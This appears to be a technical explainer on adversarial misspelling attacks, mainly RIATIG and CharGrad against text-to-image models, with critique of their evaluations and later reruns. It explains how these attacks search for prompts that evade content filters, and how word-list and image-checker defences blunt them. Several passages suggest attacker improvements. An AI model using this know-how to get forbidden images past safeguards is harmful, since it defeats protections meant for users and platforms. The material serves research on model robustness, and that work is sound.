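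They measure this by sensitivity, which is the number of distinct inputs that a set of misspellings produces, divided by the number of misspellings. If, as before, 20 of the 389 misspellings of "parking" from the previous section have vocabulary entries, a word-level model receives 21 distinct inputs, one for each of the 20 and one shared by all the others, so its sensitivity is about 5%. A character-level model receives 389 distinct inputs, so its sensitivity is 100%.

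This probably explains why Gao and colleagues found the word-level model weaker on most datasets, while Pruthi and colleagues found it stronger. DeepWordBug doesn't search through alternative edits to a word, so having more of them doesn't help it. Pruthi and colleagues' attacker tries every permitted edit until one changes the answer.

In TextBugger, Li and colleagues repeat the argument about unknown words, but their program also searches, making five altered versions of each important word (four misspellings and a word of similar meaning) and keeping the one that lowers the classifier's score most. On film reviews it fooled Amazon's and Microsoft's commercial classifiers every time, while DeepWordBug fooled them 68% and 56% of the time. Some of that advantage may come from other differences, such as ranking sentences before words. Inserted spaces were the most common choice against these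 two services, and lookalike characters against IBM's. If every misspelling had become the same unknown token, the choice of misspelling would have made little difference to the score. Li and colleagues suggest that common typos may have word vectors of their own.

More recent models have almost no unknown words, but misspellings still affect them, to widely varying degrees. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) cites a test in which misspellings lowered the text classification accuracy of RoBERTa, a model with a byte-level tokeniser, by 33%. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), DeepWordBug changed a quarter of the predictions of ModernBERT, a newer classifier, and lowered GPT-4o's performance at judging long answers by about 10%. The figures of 68% and 48% come from two small networks from 2018 and are not a reliable guide to current systems.

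### Erasing a word and choosing how to misspell it

Misspelling "dreadful" can help a word-level attacker in two ways. It erases the word, which may change the model's answer, and it lets the attacker choose freely among "dredful", "draedful" and any other string that erases the word equally well. DeepWordBug makes little use of this choice, since it limits the number of edits but picks the letters at random.

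The first gain needs only a model that handles the misspelling badly, and the character-level CNN shows that such a model can have any kind of tokeniser. The second depends on the collapse into an unknown token, or on a program that drops words missing from its vocabulary, as AttnGAN's does. An attacker therefore can't assume that one misspelling will work because another fooled the model. On a character-level model, "dredful" and "draedful" are different inputs, so swapping one for the other to make the text look tidier may break the attack.

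## The RIATIG attack on text-to-image models

RIATIG has to make an image generator draw a particular thing from a text that doesn't seem to describe it. This is harder than DeepWordBug's task, which is only to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Misspelling "bus" may stop a model from drawing a bus, but it won't make the model draw a clock. Liu and colleagues therefore built the attack around a search for words that make the target appear in the image, and misspellings are only one kind of change that the search tries.

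The stated motive for RIATIG is the usual one, getting past content filters, but its experiments targeted harmless COCO photographs, such as the flying clock. The experiments therefore test whether the attack can produce a chosen picture, but not whether it can get a forbidden one past a filter.

### The objective

The attacker has a target image *y<sub>t</sub>* and an ordinary description of it, *x<sub>t</sub>*, and looks for a text *x*\* that solves

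$$\arg\max_{x^*}\; S_i\big(G(x^*),\, y_t\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_t(x^*, x_t) > \eta$$

where *G* now stands for the whole text-to-image model, from tokeniser to picture. *S<sub>i</sub>* measures how similar two images are, and *D<sub>t</sub>* measures how far apart two texts are in meaning. The picture should be as close as possible to the target, while the text stays at least a distance *η* from the target's description.

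Both measures use CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for texts. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, and the attack compares two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$S_i(a, b) = \frac{E_i(a) \cdot E_i(b)}{\lVert E_i(a) \rVert\, \lVert E_i(b) \rVert}, \qquad D_t(a, b) = 1 - \frac{E_t(a) \cdot E_t(b)}{\lVert E_t(a) \rVert\, \lVert E_t(b) \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Liu and colleagues chose CLIP because older measures compared images only by category. Such a measure would match two pictures that both contain a bus, even if the bus's color and surroundings differed.

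The objective does not require *x*\* to be good English or to resemble the attacker's starting text. Liu and colleagues handle readability separately, by limiting the changes the search may make and tidying the results afterwards. They report no value for *η*, although it determines which texts count as unrelated to the target.

### Breeding better prompts

An attacker can improve an adversarial image by changing each pixel very slightly, but can't change words this gradually, since no word is 1% of the way from "bus" to "clock". RIATIG therefore uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, combines the best ones and randomly changes the results.

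The search starts from a text unrelated to the target image, such as the caption about the red double-decker bus. The program makes 300 altered copies of this text, and the target model generates a picture from each one. The program then measures each copy's fitness as the CLIP similarity between its picture and the target image.

The 25 fittest candidates become possible parents for the next generation of 50. For each new member, the program draws two parents at random, favoring the fitter ones, and combines them into one sentence, a step called crossover. For example, the parents "a red clock parking in let" and "a red bus flying in let" could produce "a red clock flying in let", which is closer to the target than either parent.

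The algorithm converts each candidate's fitness into a probability of becoming a parent using the softmax function, the same exponential weighting that AttnGAN uses for its word vectors. The fitness scores are cosines and differ too little for this weighting to matter much. A candidate with a fitness of 0.8 is only *e*<sup>0.2</sup>, or about 1.22, times as likely to become a parent as one with 0.6. Most of the selection for better prompts must therefore come from discarding every candidate outside the top 25.

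Each child may then mutate, with a probability *p<sub>m</sub>* that starts at 0.8. After every generation, the program updates it:

$$p_m \leftarrow \alpha\, p_m + \frac{\beta}{\lvert s_c - s_{c-1} \rvert}$$

Here *s<sub>c</sub>* is the best fitness in generation *c*, and *α* and *β* are scaling constants. If the best score goes from 0.60 to 0.70, the second term is 10*β*. If it then creeps from 0.70 to 0.71, the term is 100*β*, so a search that has stalled mutates more. (A working program also has to cap the result at 1 and deal with two equal scores in a row, which would mean dividing by zero.)

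The program saves a child whenever its picture is similar enough to the target and its text is far enough from the target's description. The program checks the text distance only at this point, and the fitness score does not include it, so the search could in principle produce better and better descriptions of the target without being able to save any of them.

### Choosing and changing a word

The program first selects which word in the sentence to change. In the white-box setting, it calculates how much a small change in each word's vector would affect the fitness. In the black-box setting, it deletes each word in turn and measures how much the fitness changes. This resembles DeepWordBug's Replace-1 score, except that the word is deleted instead of replaced with an unknown token, and each measurement requires generating an image.

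A softmax again turns these measurements into probabilities, and again it shrinks the differences between them. Suppose that deleting "bus" from "a red bus parking in a lot" changes the fitness by 0.20 and that deleting any other word changes it by 0.02. "Bus" is then ten times as important as "lot", but its chance of being picked is about 17%, compared with 14% for each of the other words. In the code that Liu and colleagues released, the user can switch off choosing words by importance.

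The program can change the chosen word by inserting a space, swapping two letters, deleting a letter, or replacing a letter with a lookalike, such as "o" with "0". Liu and colleagues expect people to still understand the word after a change like this.

The program can also replace the whole word. It looks for candidates in Word2vec, a table of word vectors in which words used in similar contexts lie close together. It searches near the words of the target description, because searching only near the starting text would find more words about buses and roads and rarely any related to a clock. It discards the closest matches, which would reveal the target. It then uses WordNet, a dictionary database, to remove words of the wrong part of speech, and a language model to remove those that don't fit the surrounding sentence.

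The published prompts produced by this step include a "zeedonk" on the side of a hill, a "chinkapin" in a field, and a tree next to "Baruntse". A zeedonk is a cross between a zebra and a donkey, a chinkapin is a kind of chestnut, and Baruntse is a mountain in Nepal. All three words are real, but rare enough that many readers wouldn't know what to picture.

After the search, a final stage edits the saved prompts. The program tries different prepositions in different places and keeps the most natural version. It also chooses among misspellings that Liu and colleagues consider equivalent.

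### How the experiments measured success

The CLIP score guides the search, so it would be a poor measure of the outcome. Liu and colleagues used a different model, ViLT, and a measure called R-precision. ViLT ranks 100 descriptions by how well they match the generated picture. One description is the target's, and the other 99 come from other images chosen at random. The attack succeeds at R-1 if the target's description ranks first and at R-3 if it ranks in the top three. A random ranking would succeed 1% of the time at R-1 and 3% at R-3.

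R-precision is a fairly loose measure. Few of the 99 other descriptions are likely to mention a clock, so "a clock is flying in the blue sky" might well rank first for a picture of a clock on a wall. A high score shows that the picture has roughly the right subject, but it is weaker evidence that the details match, and Liu and colleagues rejected category-level measures because of those details.

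For the naturalness of the text they used perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds it. For a text of *n* tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Big)$$

where *p* is the probability that the language model, here GPT-2, gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/420, the perplexity would be 420, as though GPT-2 were guessing among 420 equally likely tokens each time. Lower values mean more ordinary text.

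A third measure compares the adversarial text with the target's description. It is listed in the results as "semantic distance", but the paper defines it as a cosine similarity, computed with a separate model called the Universal Sentence Encoder. Lower values are better because they mean that the texts are unrelated, as the objective requires.

### Ten prompts for each model

Liu and colleagues made ten adversarial prompts for each of six models.

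| Model | Setting | R-1 | R-3 | Similarity to target text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGAN | White-box | 8/10 | 9/10 | 0.24 | 522.63 |
| DM-GAN | White-box | 8/10 | 10/10 | 0.27 | 420.16 |
| DF-GAN | White-box | 9/10 | 10/10 | 0.34 | 558.81 |
| DALL·E mini | Black-box | 9/10 | 10/10 | 0.27 | 420.16 |
| DALL·E 2 | Black-box | 10/10 | 10/10 | 0.27 | 872.03 |
| Imagen | Black-box | 10/10 | 10/10 | 0.23 | 704.09 |

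Surprisingly, the attack did slightly worse on the models whose internals it could access. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because these older models generate worse images. Even with ordinary captions, AttnGAN and DM-GAN reach an R-precision of only 85% to 89%, so 8 out of 10 may be close to the best any prompt could do.

Some of the model names in the black-box rows refer to substitutes. OpenAI and Google hadn't released DALL·E or Imagen, so Liu and colleagues attacked DALL·E mini, which they consider comparable to DALL·E, and an open reimplementation of Imagen. Only DALL·E 2 had a public interface, with 15 free credits per account. They developed its prompts on a version from LAION, a group that publishes open models and datasets, and then tried them on OpenAI's service. The DALL·E 2 result is therefore the only one from a closed commercial system. The Imagen result is little evidence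 about Google's model unless the reimplementation behaves the same way.

The prompts for DM-GAN and DALL·E mini have the same perplexity, 420.16, and the same text similarity. The two searches used different models and should have produced different prompts, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. If one perplexity figure is a copying error, it's probably DM-GAN's, because a later experiment with different sources of substitute words also gives 420.16 for DALL·E mini. Such an error wouldn't affect the success rates.

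Liu and colleagues describe the prompts as fluent compared with normal text, but they give no perplexity for unaltered captions. Readers can compare the figures only with those for other attacks, which the team ran on the same three black-box models.

| Attack | R-1, DALL·E mini | R-1, DALL·E 2 | R-1, Imagen | Similarity to target text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIATIG | 9/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 0.23–0.27 | 420–872 |
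| Macaronic prompting | 8/10 | 9/10 | 6/10 | 0.39–0.46 | 4,931–6,815 |
| Evocative prompting | 6/10 | 7/10 | 4/10 | 0.14–0.17 | 5,608–6,139 |
| Hidden vocabulary | 3/10 | 4/10 | 2/10 | 0.16–0.18 | 5,074–5,285 |
| Lookalike letters | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0.06–0.09 | 982–1,116 |
| TextFooler | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0.16–0.18 | 1,848–2,625 |

The first three competing methods use made-up words or gibberish. The last two come from untargeted attacks, so their scores of zero aren't surprising. On DALL·E mini and DALL·E 2, RIATIG beat macaronic prompting by only one prompt out of ten, which could easily be luck. Its clearer advantage is that its text is much less strange.

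All five rival attacks failed completely on AttnGAN, DM-GAN and DF-GAN. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the models' small, single-language training sets. A more direct reason may be that AttnGAN's code drops any word that isn't in its vocabulary, so a made-up word never reaches the text encoder.

### Larger runs and repeated pictures

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is 69–100% for 10 successes and 44–97% for 8. Liu and colleagues therefore made 50 more prompts for each of two models, each with a different starting text and target. DF-GAN drew the target in 42 of 50 cases and DALL·E mini in 45, which narrows the intervals to 71–93% and 78–97%. At R-3 the counts were 46 and 47.

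Success rates remained high in the larger run, but perplexity rose by half on both models, to 838 for DF-GAN and 641 for DALL·E mini. The low perplexities on the first ten prompts may therefore have been due to chance.

Liu and colleagues also repeated the attack with ten different target images that shared one meaning. Success hardly varied, averaging 9.2 out of 10 for DF-GAN and 9.7 for DALL·E mini. They then gave each finished prompt to the black-box models ten times and report an R-3 of 100%. Because the models make new random choices on each run, this rules out prompts that worked only by chance on a single run.

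### How much the misspellings contribute

One experiment replaced RIATIG's mutations with random insertions, swaps and deletions. R-1 success fell from 9 out of 10 to 0 on DALL·E mini, and from 9 to 1 on DF-GAN. The random version also lacked the other refinements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of word substitution. A second experiment changed only the source of the substitute words. With WordNet instead of Word2vec, success fell to 4 out of 10 on DALL·E mini and 5 on DF-GAN. With GloVe, another table of word vectors, it was 7 on DALL·E mini and 8 on DF-GAN.

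The target seems to appear in the picture mainly because of the replacement words. One would expect this from a word-level model, in which a misspelling outside the vocabulary can remove "bus" but can't add "clock".

The results for DM-GAN don't fit this account. Random mutations succeeded 7 times out of 10 on that model, compared with 8 for the full attack. If DM-GAN's program handles words missing from its vocabulary as AttnGAN's does, typos could only delete words from the starting text or occasionally turn one into another. It's hard to see how that would produce the right picture so often. Perhaps the "insertions" included more than spaces. Liu and colleagues don't comment on the result.

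Misspellings can also make a prompt seem less related to the target than it is. The published prompts contain "colck" and "tran". If the target is a picture of a clock, an encoder may place a sentence with "colck" far enough from the target's description to meet the distance requirement, even though a reader would still see the word "clock". Liu and colleagues chose these typos because people can read through them. That helps the attacker when the misspelt word belongs to the innocent starting text, but if the word names the target, readers can recognise what the prompt is meant to produce. The researchers ran no test with human readers, so the low similarity figures don't measure how many prompts would seem unrelated to a person.

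### Later tests of the attack

RIATIG has had far lower success rates when other researchers have used it as a baseline for their own attacks. In *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks*, Zhang, Wang and Liu (2024) tried to make Stable Diffusion 2.1 draw one of ten objects, such as a pizza or a panda, from 100 unrelated sentences. They generated ten pictures for each combination of sentence and object, and counted how often a classifier based on CLIP found the object in at least one. RIATIG succeeded in 4.6% of cases when it could replace words and 2.9% when it could only add five words at the end, compared with 0.3% for the unaltered sentences.

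These rules were stricter than RIATIG's own. In the first version, the attack had to keep every noun of the original sentence, so with the bus caption it would have had to add a clock to the picture without removing the bus. Zhang, Wang and Liu's own attack reached 44.8% and 35.1% under the same rules, so the task was possible, but their attack had the advantage of access to the text encoder's internals. They attribute RIATIG's results to its search being more random without gradients to guide it.

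They also object that RIATIG's prompts contain fabricated words that are easy to detect. Their example of such a word from earlier attacks is "Napatree", which appears in one of RIATIG's published prompts, but it is a real name, from Napatree Point, a beach in Rhode Island. The mistake supports their complaint in a way, because a reader who takes a word for gibberish will be suspicious of the prompt even if the word is real.

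Peng, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Prompt Attack Against Text-to-Image Generation Models*, tested RIATIG on stand-ins for the same three large models, this time with two defences in place. They treated ten everyday COCO categories, including clocks, kites and birds, as forbidden. A word list blocked prompts that named these objects, and an image checker blocked pictures that looked like them. The table compares the R-1 success rates.

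| Model | Liu and colleagues, ten prompts | Peng and colleagues, ten images (average of ten runs) | Peng and colleagues, larger test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E or DALL·E mini | 9/10 | 0.8/10 | 8.65% |
| DALL·E 2 | 10/10 | 0.5/10 | 8.55% |
| Imagen | 10/10 | 0.9/10 | 7.80% |

*UPAM* (2024), the conference version of this work, had already reported the same RIATIG success rates, so the two papers count as one test.

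The image checker probably causes much of the drop. It blocks a generated picture if its CLIP vector is too similar to those of forbidden pictures. RIATIG's search pushes the picture's CLIP vector towards a target that is itself forbidden, so the closer it gets, the more likely the checker is to block the picture. A blocked picture counts as a failure and provides no fitness score to guide the search.

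Peng and colleagues also stopped each attempt after ten minutes. In the ten-image test, RIATIG made about 375 queries per attempt on the first two models. If they kept the original population sizes, the first generation used 300 of these queries, leaving enough for one or two more generations. The time limit can't explain every failure, because some searches evidently ended early with a prompt that didn't work. On the first model, 92% of attempts failed. If all of those had lasted the full ten minutes, the average time per attempt would have been at least 552 seconds, but it was 426.

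Perplexity was also higher on the COCO images, between 965 and 1,076, compared with the 420 that Liu and colleagues first reported for DALL·E mini. This again suggests that the earliest prompts were unusually fluent.

Neither rerun repeats the original experiment, in which the attacker could change any word and no image checker intervened. The 42 and 45 successes out of 50 remain the best evidence for that setting, though they come from the attack's own designers.

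*VerifyPrompt* (2024) instead uses RIATIG to identify which model is running behind a company's interface. With RIATIG's prompts, the identification was right 75% to 80% of the time across four models, including DALL·E 3. This works only if the prompts affect the models differently, so an attacker who develops a prompt on a public stand-in can't count on the closed model to draw the same thing.

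## Choosing the misspelling closest to ordinary text

RIATIG's search misspells words at random and keeps the changes that bring the picture closer to the target, so a finished prompt may contain words that are altered more than necessary. The last stage of the attack tries to replace them with simpler misspellings. If a prompt contains "parnikg", and the model's vocabulary has neither "parnikg" nor "paking", Liu and colleagues prefer "paking" because it has fewer modifications and is closer to ordinary text.

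They explain the rule only through this example, but it's easy to write out. Let *V* be the vocabulary, *o* the ordinary word, *w* the misspelling that the search left in the prompt, and *d* some measure of how far apart two strings are. If *w* is not in *V*, the attacker replaces it with

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w' \notin V} d(w', o)$$

Without the condition under the "min", the answer would always be the ordinary word itself, at a distance of zero, and "parking" would be back in the prompt. If *w* is in the vocabulary, the attacker should leave it unchanged, because it has its own vector and the search may have kept it for that reason.

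In a word-level system, the attacker could go further than Liu and colleagues do. All unknown strings give the text encoder the same input, so *o* doesn't have to be the word that the misspelling came from. "A red bus waitng in a lot" would work as well as "a red bus parnikg in a lot". A correctly spelt word missing from the vocabulary would be even better, because the prompt would contain no typo. If "idling" had no entry, for example, the attacker could write "a red bus idling in a lot".

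### Counting the edits

Liu and colleagues don't define "modification". The obvious candidate is edit distance, which in its basic form is the fewest letters one must insert, delete or substitute to turn one string into another.

A program finds the distance by comparing longer and longer beginnings of the two words. Let *D*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* letters of one word and the first *j* letters of the other. Turning *i* letters into nothing takes *i* deletions, so *D*(*i*, 0) = *i*, and likewise *D*(0, *j*) = *j*. Every other value follows from three earlier ones:

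$$D(i,j) = \min \begin{cases} D(i-1,\,j) + 1 & \text{(delete a letter)} \\ D(i,\,j-1) + 1 & \text{(insert a letter)} \\ D(i-1,\,j-1) + c & \text{(keep or substitute a letter)} \end{cases}$$

where *c* is 0 if the two letters are the same and 1 if they differ. For "parking" (down the side) and "paking" (along the top), the values are:

| | – | p | a | k | i | n | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
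| – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| p | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| a | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| r | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| k | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| i | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| n | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| g | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The distance is the number in the bottom right corner, 1. The "p" and the "a" match and add nothing, deleting the "r" adds 1, and the last four letters match again. The same calculation gives 2 for "parnikg", which has as many letters as "parking" but differs from it in the fourth and sixth. Substituting both letters takes two edits, and no other way takes fewer.

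So "paking" is the closest to "parking" by edit distance. But "paking" and "parnikg" are each one step away if one counts the operations of RIATIG's program, which can swap any two inner letters in a single operation.

Swaps of neighbouring letters cause a similar problem. The formula counts a swap as two edits, as Gao and colleagues did in DeepWordBug. Spelling correctors often count it as one, since typing two letters in the wrong order is a single slip. *Query Spelling Correction using Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (Lahmann, 2024) describes a well-known corrector by Peter Norvig that does this. To count a swap as one edit, the formula needs a fourth option, *D*(*i* − 2, *j* − 2) + 1, which is available when the last two letters of one beginning are those of the other in reverse.

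| Misspelling of "parking" | What changed | Distance if a swap counts as one | Distance if a swap counts as two |
|---|---|---|---|
| paking | "r" deleted | 1 | 1 |
| parknig | "i" and "n" swapped | 1 | 2 |
| parnikg | "k" and "n" swapped across the "i" | 2 | 2 |
| praknig | "a" and "r" swapped, "i" and "n" swapped | 2 | 4 |
| prkg | "a", "i" and "n" deleted | 3 | 3 |

"Paking" and "parknig" tie if a swap counts as one edit, but "paking" ranks ahead if it counts as two. The last two rows also change places. An attacker who counts a swap as two edits would choose "prkg" over "praknig", though most readers would surely find "praknig" easier to read.

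### What readers find hard

Edit distance gives every letter the same weight, but some letters matter more to readers than others. In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* (2006), Rayner, White and colleagues tracked the eyes of 30 students at Durham as they read 80 sentences. In the altered sentences, the researchers swapped two letters in every content word of five or more letters, about 40% of all words, and varied where in the word they made the swap.

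| Swapped letters | Example | Words per minute | Loss of speed | Eye fixations per sentence | Average fixation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | – | 10.4 | 236 ms |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% | 11.4 | 244 ms |
| At the end | problme | 189 | 26% | 12.6 | 246 ms |
| At the beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% | 13.0 | 259 ms |

"Probelm", "problme" and "rpoblem" are all the same edit distance from "problem", whether a swap counts as one edit or two, but errors like "rpoblem" slowed readers about three times as much as errors like "probelm". The students answered questions about the sentences with high accuracy, although half of them said they hadn't understood a few words.

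Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, also found that swapping outer letters slows both young adults and people over 65 more than swapping inner ones. White worked on both studies, and the later one adapted sentences from her earlier research, so the two are only partly independent. Still, RIATIG's rule of never deleting or swapping the first or last letter looks sensible. The same evidence doesn't support its inserted spaces, which can cut off a word's last letter, as in "towe r" and "fiel d" from the published prompts.

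The kind of edit matters as well as the place. The 2006 paper summarises a 1975 test of substitutions by Rayner and a colleague. Replacing two inner letters of "problem" with similar-looking ones ("pncblem") doubled reading time, and replacing them with dissimilar ones ("prkylem") tripled it. Swapping two inner letters, as in "probelm", added only about 12%, although all three misspellings are at a distance of 2 if a swap counts as two edits. The swap and substitution figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

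None of these experiments tested a deletion such as "paking" or a swap across another letter such as "parnikg". They show that edit distance is a crude guide, but they can't settle whether Liu and colleagues ranked their own two examples correctly. The closest thing to evidence is a web page from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge about an internet hoax, which claimed that the order of the letters doesn't matter as long as the first and last stay in place. The page offers "Cragdimbe Utinsivery" as a counterexample. Both words keep their first and last letters in place, but their inner letters have moved further than in the hoax message, and they seem much harder to read. That would count against "parnikg", whose "k" and "n" have each moved two places, although it's the writer's impression rather than a measurement.

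Reading speed doesn't quite measure what matters to the attacker, which is whether people notice the misspelling. A misspelling can slow readers a little without their noticing it, and the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit remarks that people quite often miss swapped inner letters. A moderator looking for signs of an attack would presumably notice more of them. But a RIATIG prompt often contains only one or two misspellings, while the students in Durham read text with four in every ten words misspelled.

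### Measuring the difference in pixels

The Cyrillic "а" shows another weakness of edit distance. Substituting it for the Latin "a" in "parking" costs one edit, the same as writing "pxrking", but one is invisible and the other isn't. Kou, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *Character As Pixels*, measure the visible difference instead. They take a picture of each character and compare which pixels the two characters cover:

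$$D(c_1, c_2) = 1 - \frac{\lvert P(c_1) \cap P(c_2) \rvert}{\lvert P(c_1) \cup P(c_2) \rvert}$$

Here *P*(*c*) is the set of pixels in the character *c*. If "o" covers 100 pixels and "ö" covers the same 100 plus 12 for the dots, their difference is 1 − 100/112, or about 0.11. The difference ranges from 0 for identical characters to 1 for characters that share no pixels. The difference between two prompts is the sum of these differences over all their characters.

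This measure compares strings character by character, so it only works for strings of the same length and can't rank "paking". It also treats a swap of two letters as two substitutions, so it counts the pixel difference between "l" and "e" twice for "probelm", although people read that misspelling fairly easily.

Kou and colleagues built the measure into an attack called CharGrad. Unlike RIATIG, CharGrad is meant to remove one thing from the picture and leave the rest, for instance to make a brown dog some other color by altering the word "brown". It searches for the successful prompt with the smallest pixel difference from the original. The program uses CLIP to score how well the picture matches the attacked word and how well it matches the rest of the prompt. An attack counts as successful if the second score has risen relative to the first.

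The program first replaces the letters of the attacked word with random characters, which usually ruins the word. It then restores the original letters one at a time, starting where the replacement looks most different from the original, until restoring another would make the attack fail. At each position still altered, it tries five other characters and uses the resulting pictures to estimate which replacement would do more damage for the same visible change. Finally, it moves the changes to other letters in the word, in case changing the same number of pixels there has a stronger effect.

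### What closeness costs on other models

RIATIG's rule, which replaces "parnikg" with "paking", and CharGrad's objective both minimise a distance under a condition. RIATIG's condition is that the vocabulary lacks the new word, which can be checked against a list, but testing a candidate in CharGrad requires generating an image.

Kou and colleagues compared CharGrad with a simpler method that always chooses the least visible replacement and keeps altering letters until the attack works. They used 1,000 COCO captions as prompts for Stable Diffusion and targeted one word in each.

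| Method | Characters altered in the attacked word | Pixel difference | Attack score per unit of pixel difference (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacements | 78.8% | 523.35 | 0.182 |
| Least visible replacement first | 61.7% | 53.29 | 0.372 |
| CharGrad | 17.1% | 71.22 | 4.049 |

(The formula gives at most 1 per character, so the researchers must have scaled up the pixel differences.)

The simple method, which always takes the least visible character, altered 61.7% of the characters in the attacked words, compared with 17.1% for CharGrad. On captions from another collection, Flickr30k, the figures were 55.2% and 11.5%. The simple method's total pixel difference was lower, by a quarter on COCO, because its changes were fainter. Each character CharGrad altered differed from the original about five times as much, on average. Which method stays closer to ordinary text therefore depends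 on whether closeness is measured by edit distance, where CharGrad does better, or by pixel difference, where the simple method does. Kou and colleagues didn't ask readers which method's changes are harder to spot.

The 61.7% also suggests that altered words were not interchangeable on Stable Diffusion. In a word-level system whose vocabulary lacks the altered word, the first replacement makes the word unknown and further ones change nothing. The simple method would then succeed after one letter or, apart from luck with the noise, not at all. One letter is 20% of a five-letter word such as "brown". Since the method typically had to alter well over half of the letters, the later replacements must have affected the model.

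On a model like that, an attacker can accept more alterations, as the simple method does, or stay closer to ordinary text by using more queries to find a few alterations that work. CharGrad needed an average of 220 queries per attack on COCO, or 92 without its last step. In a word-level system, swapping one unknown word for another needs no queries.

RIATIG's refinement assumes that swaps are free. In the pseudocode that Liu and colleagues published, the program refines the saved prompts after the search has ended, and it doesn't generate another picture to see whether they still work. If "parnikg" and "paking" are different inputs, the attacker should treat the tidier prompt as a new candidate and keep it only if

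$$S_i\big(G(x'),\, y_t\big) > \varepsilon$$

where *x′* is the refined prompt and *ε* is the similarity that the search required before it saved a prompt. This takes one more picture for every change, which is little next to the 300 that the search generates in its first round alone. Liu and colleagues don't mention such a check.

### Finding out whether a word is unknown

A white-box attacker can check whether a misspelling is in the model's vocabulary. Even obvious typos are worth checking, because a vocabulary like AttnGAN's includes every typo in the training captions, and the misspellings closest to ordinary words are the most likely to have entries. For example, people are more likely to type "paking" than "parnikg" by accident. The attacker therefore wants the most natural misspelling that doesn't appear in the training captions.

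For the black-box setting, Liu and colleagues use the 2.2-million-entry version of GloVe as a surrogate for the target model's vocabulary. The Stanford NLP Group, which publishes GloVe, built this version from 840 billion tokens of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. If GloVe has no entry for a word, the attacker assumes that the target model has none either.

This assumption can fail in two ways.

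| In the target's vocabulary? | In GloVe? | What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Uses the misspelling | Correct: the input stays the same |
| No | Yes | Rejects it | Mistake: a usable misspelling goes to waste |
| Yes | No | Uses it | Mistake: the input changes, and perhaps the picture too |
| Yes | Yes | Rejects it | Correct |

If the attacker needlessly rejects "paking", the prompt still works, but it contains "parnikg" instead, which looks less like ordinary text. Wrongly accepting "paking" can spoil the attack, because the model then looks up a vector for it that was never tested in the search. The attack can also be spoiled if the original misspelling is in the target's vocabulary but not in GloVe's. The attacker then takes it for an unknown word and replaces it, although its vector may have helped to produce the picture.

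GloVe's size makes the harmless mistake much more common. Gao and colleagues estimate that a typical dictionary has no more than 50,000 words. A dictionary of that size could contain at most 2.3% of GloVe's entries, so for at least 97.7% of them, an attacker who relies on GloVe would wrongly assume that the word is in the target's dictionary. The harmful mistake requires a string that is in the target's dictionary but not in GloVe, such as a rare typo from a single caption.

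Capitalization is a smaller complication, because this version of GloVe has separate entries for capitalized words, while AttnGAN's program converts everything to lower case. A misspelling might be in GloVe only as a capitalized surname, so whether the attacker finds it can depend on which form they look up.

### The typos in GloVe

GloVe has vectors for many misspellings found in web text, such as "garantee", "experiance", "retreived" and "realy". Each of these vectors differs from the correct word's vector in roughly the same direction. Lahmann built a spelling corrector that adds the average difference to a misspelt word's vector, which often leads to the correct spelling.

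Lahmann found the best score such a corrector could reach by counting how many real search queries it could fix in principle. Of the 21,909 queries in the test set, 2,745 needed correcting, and 1,898 of those could be fixed by replacing words one for one. In 1,820 of the 1,898, or 96%, both the wrong word and the right one were in GloVe. Some of the wrong words may have been real words in the wrong place, like "packing" for "parking", which any word list would contain, so the share for true misspellings alone could be lower.

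A user in a fast.ai forum thread on correcting spelling errors, *NLP*, similarly reports that roughly 600 of about 700 misspellings in their own texts were in a slightly smaller version of GloVe, also made from Common Crawl. This evidence is informal, but it comes from different texts.

The surrogate therefore rules out many of the misspellings that would look most natural in RIATIG's prompts. "Realy" is one deletion away from "really", and many readers wouldn't notice the error. A black-box attacker who relies on GloVe has to reject it, and might end up with "raelly" or something odder, even if the target's vocabulary contains neither. RIATIG makes its edits at random, so a smaller share of its misspellings will be in GloVe than the 96% for search queries. But its refinement step looks for the misspellings nearest to the correct word, where common typos are most concentrated.

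Liu and colleagues describe "paking" as out-of-vocabulary without naming the vocabulary. It may well be among 2.2 million strings from the web, and if so, their example would fail their own black-box test.

A list made from edited text would reject fewer typos. One participant in the forum thread looked at the GloVe version based on Wikipedia and newswire, which has 400,000 entries, and didn't see the misspellings that others had found. Another found far fewer of them in Word2vec, which Google trained on news articles. But a smaller list makes the harmful mistake more likely, because it lacks more of the words and typos that the target model may recognize. For an attacker who doesn't check the picture again, the larger GloVe list is probably the better choice, even though it rejects too many typos.

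### No test of the step on its own

Liu and colleagues ran several follow-up experiments, but they didn't switch the refinement off in any of them. One experiment uses GloVe, but to supply replacement words during the search, not to check whether a misspelling is unknown. The results therefore don't show how much the refinement contributes to the low perplexity, or whether it ever makes an attack fail.

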